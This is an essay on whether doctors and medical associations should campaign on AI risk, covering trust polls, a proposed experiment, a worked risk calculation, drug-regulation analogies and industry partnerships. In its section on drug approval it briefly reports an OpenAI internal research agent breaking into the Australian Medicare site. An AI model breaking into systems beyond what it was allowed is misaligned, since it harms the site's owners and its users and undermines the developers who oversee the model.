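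Doctors could contribute more on disease. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide and donated much of the vaccine, and an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the successful WHO campaign. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union was also producing smallpox as a weapon. Chinese and American doctors could plausibly share early warnings of unusual outbreaks, but they shouldn't expect such cooperation to reveal what either government is doing in secret.

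### How far people trust doctors and nurses

Polls mostly support Armitage's claim that the public trusts health professionals. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, based on a December 2025 poll, reports that 75% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics as high or very high, compared with 57% for doctors and 7% for members of Congress. In Britain, Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* found that 92% of adults trusted nurses to tell the truth and 85% trusted doctors. It also found that 90% trusted engineers, so doctors there have no advantage in trust over engineers.

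Doctors were the most trusted profession in a September survey of 31 countries by Ipsos (2026). On average, 58% of people found them trustworthy, compared with 57% for scientists, 31% for tech entrepreneurs and 23% for AI chatbots. In the United States, only 22% found tech entrepreneurs trustworthy, and 38% found them untrustworthy. The British figure of 85% for doctors comes from a poll that asked a different question, so the gap between it and the 58% average does not show that Britons trust doctors more than people in other countries do.

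Nurses are the most trusted profession and outscore doctors in both the American and the British polls. Yet doctors lead the campaigns on catastrophic risk, and nurses cannot sign the Physicians for AI Safety statement.

American trust in doctors rose early in the pandemic and then fell sharply. In Gallup's polling, the share of people who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, fell to 53% in 2024, and has since recovered slightly to 57%. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) found a steeper fall in the share of adults with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals, from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

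The survey covered more than 443,000 people, but they came from commercial online panels, and the question changed partway through. Until August 2022 the question was whether physicians and hospitals would do the right thing about COVID-19, and afterwards it was whether they would do what is right in general. About 4,000 people answered both versions, and their answers were strongly correlated. People who were more trusting on one version therefore tended to be more trusting on the other, but one wording could still have drawn lower scores from everybody.

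Most Americans still trust the doctors they know. In August, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% were confident that their own healthcare provider gave them trustworthy information about public health, almost the same as in 2024. It also points out that trust, which fell during the pandemic, has been fairly flat since 2023 in the data that Perlis and colleagues used. But a campaign depends on trust in doctors people don't know, which is weaker, because the senators and television viewers it addresses are not the speakers' patients.

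Professional bodies still have considerable standing. The American Medical Association's *Survey shows need to rebuild trust in evidence-based health information* cites another Annenberg survey, in which about 73% of Americans expressed confidence in the association.

Perlis and colleagues asked people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals to explain why. The most common theme, found in 35% of 200 answers sorted by a language model, was that money came before patients. Independence from AI companies may therefore matter more to a medical campaign than the profession's average trust score. The public is also growing warier of the industry. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and that fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly.

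In the United States, Democrats rate doctors 16 points higher than Republicans do, and nurses 17 points higher, according to Gallup. Yet AI is not a polarized issue among Americans, according to an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). An American doctor who speaks about AI therefore brings a partisan gap to an issue on which the parties don't yet differ much. British doctors may be better placed. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, trust scientists, professors and teachers much less than other people do, but Ipsos (2025) does not list doctors or nurses among the professions with such a gap.

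### Whom people trust about AI

Public trust in doctors may not extend to what they say about AI. When Edelman surveyed Americans, 71% trusted friends and family to tell the truth about generative AI, 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers, and 24% trusted government leaders. Doctors and nurses were not among the choices. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, university AI researchers and international bodies were the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, and one person in five trusted nobody. The institute's summary of the most trusted groups does not mention clinicians.

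Other researchers have compared trust in clinicians with trust in AI, rather than testing whether people trust clinicians' warnings about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans trusted doctors more and 16% trusted AI more. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which participants trusted health advice more when it came from a human nurse, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered even more. If warnings work the same way, a doctor's endorsement would help least with claims that seem counterintuitive, as loss of control over AI does to many people.

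No survey or experiment seems to have tested whether people believe doctors or nurses about the risks of AI. A good trial would use two short warnings, one about a chatbot that recommends dangerous drug doses and one about an AI system that its developers cannot shut down. Each would end by proposing a specific law. Researchers would randomly attribute each warning to a doctor, a nurse, a university AI researcher or nobody, keep every other word the same, and ask readers whether they supported the law.

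The experiment would be most useful if it showed whether a doctor's advantage over an AI researcher shrinks as the subject moves away from medicine, but this takes a large sample. Suppose about half of readers support the law and a difference of five percentage points would matter. Researchers need about 1,600 readers per author to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two authors of the same warning, at the usual 5% significance threshold. They need about 3,100 readers in each of four groups, or roughly 12,500 people, to detect a five-point change in the doctor's advantage between the two warnings. With all four versions of the author, the total is about 25,000.

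Some readers should also see a reply arguing that doctors don't build AI and may want to limit it for their own reasons, since opponents would make that argument. The researchers should survey readers again a month later, because the effects of climate messages had mostly faded within three weeks. They should also offer readers a chance to write to their representative, which takes more effort than ticking a box.

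*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people before and after a talk at Harvard in March. Such a survey can show that an audience changed its mind, but without random assignment it can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument. People who go to a talk on extinction are also already interested in the subject.

A second trial should test the same warnings on legislators' staff. They hear from doctors' lobbyists regularly, and may give medical credentials more weight than the public does, or much less.

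## How health advocacy could distort AI priorities

The more people trust doctors on AI, the more influence doctors will have over which dangers governments tackle first. They could use that influence badly without saying anything false, because doctors have their own habits of judging what counts as evidence and which rules work, and many medical associations now do business with AI companies.

### Harms that doctors can count

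Medical students learn to rank evidence, with randomized trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. This ranking works well for choosing between two drugs, but the case for catastrophic AI risk consists mostly of expert opinion. Doctors who apply the same ranking to AI will therefore put that risk below every AI harm that has already occurred.

AI specialists may have a similar weakness. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, a category close to the problems psychologists describe with chatbots, ranked eighth. It ranked only 20th when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields. The study suggests that some risks outside people's expertise may be more noticeable, though the severity scale may also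 have missed something the experts cared about.

Advocates who work on countable harms can find out whether a remedy worked, which nobody can do after preventing an extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI could also make other catastrophes worse. Misinformation, for example, could stop people from cooperating in a pandemic. Work on present harms may therefore reduce larger dangers too, but the paper does not estimate by how much. Medical training also doesn't force doctors to wait for victims, since the Boston doctors campaigned to prevent nuclear war.

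### Benefits that warnings leave out

A group that forms to warn about a technology has little reason to count the technology's benefits. Medicine can add to this bias because doctors can often see when a treatment has hurt someone, but they rarely learn who would have lived if a new treatment had arrived sooner. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter American drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law.

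AI's benefits to health are also hard to measure. Boston Children's Hospital reported that AI had helped it diagnose more than 40 previously unresolved rare conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI's growing healthcare footprint*. Those diagnoses could change patients' lives, but the hospital is an OpenAI customer, and the figure doesn't show how many of them its doctors would have reached anyway. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* reports that people in underserved rural areas send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week, which shows demand for advice but not whether the advice was good.

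Professional bodies are less likely than campaign groups to overlook AI's benefits. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, has warned that too much regulation "is going to decrease action" and that too little could harm patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is 'happening now'*. The statement from Physicians for AI Safety doesn't mention benefits. It doesn't need to, because it is a single sentence about preventing harm, but a proposal to delay AI would need to discuss them.

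### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how both biases could change a decision. Suppose AI errors in hospitals kill 1,000 people a year for ten years, or 10,000 in all. Suppose also that an AI-assisted pandemic has a probability *p* of killing 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, in the same decade. The pandemic's expected deaths, *p* × 80 million, equal the hospital deaths when *p* is one in 8,000.

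A doctor who ignores the pandemic because it has no victims yet in effect assumes that *p* is well below that. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it.

Suppose governments could delay advanced AI by a year, but 100,000 people whom AI would have saved would die as a result. Counting only deaths, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers *p* by more than 100,000 ÷ 80 million, or 0.125 percentage points. That is ten times 0.0125%, the value of *p* at which the two dangers were equal. If *p* is 0.0125%, the delay loses more lives than it saves even if it removes the risk completely. If *p* is 1%, the delay has to remove more than an eighth of the risk.

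The thresholds also depend heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Probability at which it equals the hospital errors | Cut in probability that a one-year delay must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.125% | 1.25 percentage points |
| 80 million | 0.0125% | 0.125 percentage points |
| 8 billion | 0.000125% | 0.00125 percentage points |

Medicine can help estimate some of these numbers. Hospitals can look for AI errors, trials can measure how many lives a medical tool saves, and epidemiologists can model how many people a given virus would kill. But doctors can't estimate *p*, or how much a year's delay would change it. Both depend on how AI develops, what attackers try to do, and whether developers would use the extra year to make their systems safer.

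AI experts disagree about the probability too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. The superforecasters whose estimates the Lancet Commission used put it at 0.4%. These forecasts concern extinction and do not cover the same ten years, but they show how much the choice of expert matters. A delay would have to remove more than a fortieth of the risk if *p* were 5%, and nearly a third if it were 0.4%.

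Experts disagree partly about whether the danger is possible. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out a catastrophe. Another objected that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

Neither perfect forecasts nor medical training would settle whether human extinction is worse than a catastrophe that kills as many people but leaves survivors. In *Existential Health Care Ethics*, a 2025 issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics about human extinction, Devin Kellis and Émile Torres ask readers to compare two worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, so a billion survive in the first world and nobody survives in the second. Some philosophers think the extinction is worse because it also prevents all future generations,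 while others think only the harm to those who die matters.

### AI policy reduced to health care

Legislators naturally ask medical associations about hospitals and insurers, but they may then pass a law on clinical AI and tell voters they have dealt with AI. The AMA's June 2026 policies cover only health care. The 272 experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%) among their top three concerns. These percentages are too low to show a consensus, but all three problems reach far beyond health care.

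Advocacy with a narrow aim can also affect AI rules outside medicine. The AMA has warned that fragmented or duplicative rules could hinder the adoption of AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. Uniform rules would be easier for doctors who work in several states. But companies can use the same argument against state laws on frontier AI, and Congress could give doctors the national standard they want in a bill that also overrides those laws.

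Associations can fairly reply that they should stick to what they know. A good law on insurers' software is more useful than a vague one on superintelligence, and some clinical rules, such as requirements for independent audits, could also help outside health care. Associations could avoid most of the distortion by telling legislators which AI risks their proposals leave out.

### Rules borrowed from drug approval

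Drug approval fits general AI models poorly, although it has the appeal of making the company prove that its product is safe. A drug company tests one substance, at stated doses, for a stated disease, and patients later take the same substance. A general AI model has no single use, developers keep changing it after release, and users connect it to other software. OpenAI's o1, for example, was already out of date when the study of its emergency diagnoses came out.

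Approval before sale might also come too late. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare site was an internal research model that OpenAI was not selling. Drug law partly addresses this problem, since American companies need permission before testing most new drugs on people. A similar rule for AI would have to apply before a developer gave a powerful new model access to the internet.

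Regulators can adapt to products that change. Manufacturers update flu vaccines for new strains without repeating large efficacy trials. Since 2024, the FDA has let makers of AI devices seek advance approval for a plan of future updates. The American Medical Association wants risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine, which is closer to how the FDA regulates devices than to how it regulates drugs. These approaches could work for software that reads X-rays, but they would work less well for a general model because the regulator would still need to know what the product is for.

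Doctors could instead recommend the parts of drug regulation that don't require a fixed product, such as quick reporting of serious harm and the power to order a withdrawal. But a withdrawal order would not help much with a model that anyone can download, because copies would remain on people's computers.

### Partnerships with AI companies

An association that works with an AI company may become reluctant to criticize it, even if the company never asks it to stay quiet. Its staff may not want to endanger a project they have spent months on or lose access to the people who design the product. The AMA's research contract with the tobacco companies is an old example of this risk. The health professions now have many ties to AI companies.

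In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with the American Psychological Association (APA), whose chief executive, Arthur Evans, had earlier pressed federal regulators to investigate chatbots. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes their plans to write guidance for parents and to help clinicians and school psychologists recognize overreliance on AI. Evans says in the announcement that the work will bring psychologists' knowledge to "the people building these systems". That is a good reason to take part, but the announcement doesn't mention whether OpenAI is paying the APA or how long the arrangement will last.

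OpenAI also funds outside research, and offered up to $2 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). It had received more than 1,000 applications by January 2026. In Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms*, researchers in developmental psychology and AI called the offer a "fig leaf" and pointed out that it came a week after the company's lawyers had denied responsibility for a Californian teenager's death. They agreed that better research was urgent, but objected to OpenAI funding it and to how little the company offered.

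For a separate programme on teenagers' development, OpenAI judges proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, even if those findings are unfavourable to AI companies. It also considers how well a project complements its own research agenda, and it may prefer research that involves ChatGPT. The company could therefore influence which questions scientists study, even if they are free to publish unfavourable results.

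Most of the medical deals are about content. The AMA's journals have a multi-year agreement with OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors (Fierce Healthcare, *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*). Abridge, whose AI works with doctor-patient conversations, announced similar agreements with the AMA and the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026 (Abridge, 2026). OpenEvidence also has partnerships with national bodies for cardiologists (American College of Cardiology, 2025), emergency doctors (ACEP, 2025) and obstetricians (OpenEvidence). The Massachusetts Medical Society, which owns the *New England Journal*, lists OpenEvidence as a corporate supporter (*MMS Corporate Supporter*).

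These deals should improve medical chatbots' answers by letting them draw on good journals. Abridge and OpenEvidence mainly make tools for medical work, so the deals give associations little direct reason to keep quiet about loss of control, but more reason to soften their criticism of a partner's clinical mistakes.

There is no good evidence yet that these partnerships have silenced anyone. The AMA and the obstetricians' college both signed the American College of Physicians statement defending doctors' expertise after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. praised AI's second opinions. But that was an easy test, since the signatories were defending their own members and criticized no partner. The APA will face a harder one if ChatGPT again responds badly to a teenager in distress and it has to decide whether to criticize OpenAI by name.

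### Do extinction warnings hide present injustice?

Some bioethicists have the opposite worry, that catastrophic risk already gets too much attention. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, that extinction warnings sell "too well" and make biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy look trivial by comparison. They also argue that these warnings lead investors to fund philosophers who study future threats. In their view, ethicists should start with the power of the largest technology companies and the people AI is harming now.

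They link the warnings to longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to future generations because so many people may live in them. Kellis also criticizes longtermism in his AMA Journal of Ethics editorial. He writes that longtermism and a related academic field dominate discussion of extinction because wealthy technologists support them. He accuses some longtermists of work that perpetuates inequality and harmful eugenics.

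But Kellis still wants health professionals to work against extinction, for the sake of vulnerable people alive today. A person doesn't have to be a longtermist to worry about catastrophic AI risk. Even though the worked example counts only deaths within ten years, the pandemic can still outweigh the hospital errors.

The worry about distraction also applies to poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to wealthy groups in the global North treating extinction as the most important AI risk, and points to the misinformation that Kenya already faced before modern chatbots. A global medical campaign led from rich countries could easily repeat this mistake.

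Extinction warnings distort priorities only if they take something away from work on present harms. A common argument is that the warnings increase hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that alone would not show that they had led anyone to neglect present harms.

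Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in three online experiments in 2024. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or no news at all. People who read about existential risks became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Throughout, participants worried more about these harms than about extinction.

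In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms too.

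Individuals can worry about two risks at once more easily than institutions can divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, concluding that the experiments count against the idea that concern about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding and regulators' attention. Medical associations, at least, show little sign of this distraction, as they have written many policies on clinical AI and hardly any on extinction.

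### What advocacy costs in trust

Campaigning can also reduce some of the trust that made experts useful. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

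Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. When Zhang offered them articles about vaccines and new COVID-19 variants, about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though by much less. It raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

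The experiment may exaggerate the damage, because everyone in one group read about an endorsement that most Americans would never have noticed. Zhang also didn't check whether the effect lasted. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This suggests a medical body could lose more trust by surprising people with a partisan position than by restating one they already expected.

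Supporting a policy seems much safer than supporting a candidate. Zhang contrasts the result with a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for policies lost little or no credibility. Experts may do better still when they speak about their own subject. In *Endorsements vs. information*, a vaccine endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then the best-known American government doctor, raised people's intention to get vaccinated by 5.5 percentage points in October 2020, with no clear difference between the parties.

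Some people may dislike seeing experts campaign, even when the experts endorse no party. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 56% of Germans wanted science to guide political decisions on climate change in September 2019, and 81% wanted it to guide decisions on COVID-19 in April 2020. Agreement that scientists should stay out of politics also rose between the two surveys. Doctors who campaign on AI would therefore be wise to argue for particular laws, work with legislators from several parties and stay out of elections.

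### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest protection to adopt. An association with an AI partner should publish what it receives, how long the deal lasts, what the company gets in return and whether the contract limits criticism. Campaign groups should also publish their funding from AI safety organizations, since that money could influence them in the other direction. Ordinary conflict-of-interest forms can miss professional ambitions. Kellis declared no relevant conflicts in his editorial, but his biography says he is trying to develop a medical specialty that promotes humanity's survival. Readers benefit from knowing that, although it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

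Doctors should also state the limits of their expertise in their testimony. A doctor could tell a committee how many patients her hospital can isolate, then name the AI researchers whose forecast she is using and give its date. She could also explain that her support for a delay is a personal judgement. A legislator could then question the right person about each part. Campaigners may be tempted to leave these qualifications out, because a doctor's warning about extinction would make a more striking headline.

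Joint work with AI researchers could fill some of the gaps, and psychologists have started to work with other groups. *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026) reports that civil society leaders attended the October conference in North Carolina, and lawyers and parents also came, according to *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026). In medicine, a council of more than 50 specialty societies is developing AI training for doctors with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians (*CMSS Joins Forces with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI)*, Council of Medical Specialty Societies, 2025). But training doctors to use AI well won't help anyone estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

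A more useful project would bring clinicians together with virologists and people who test AI models, including some who doubt that AI adds much to the danger. They could estimate the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic one step at a time and publish who supplied each number. Researchers who need a developer's permission to test its model should disclose that, because the developer could withdraw permission.
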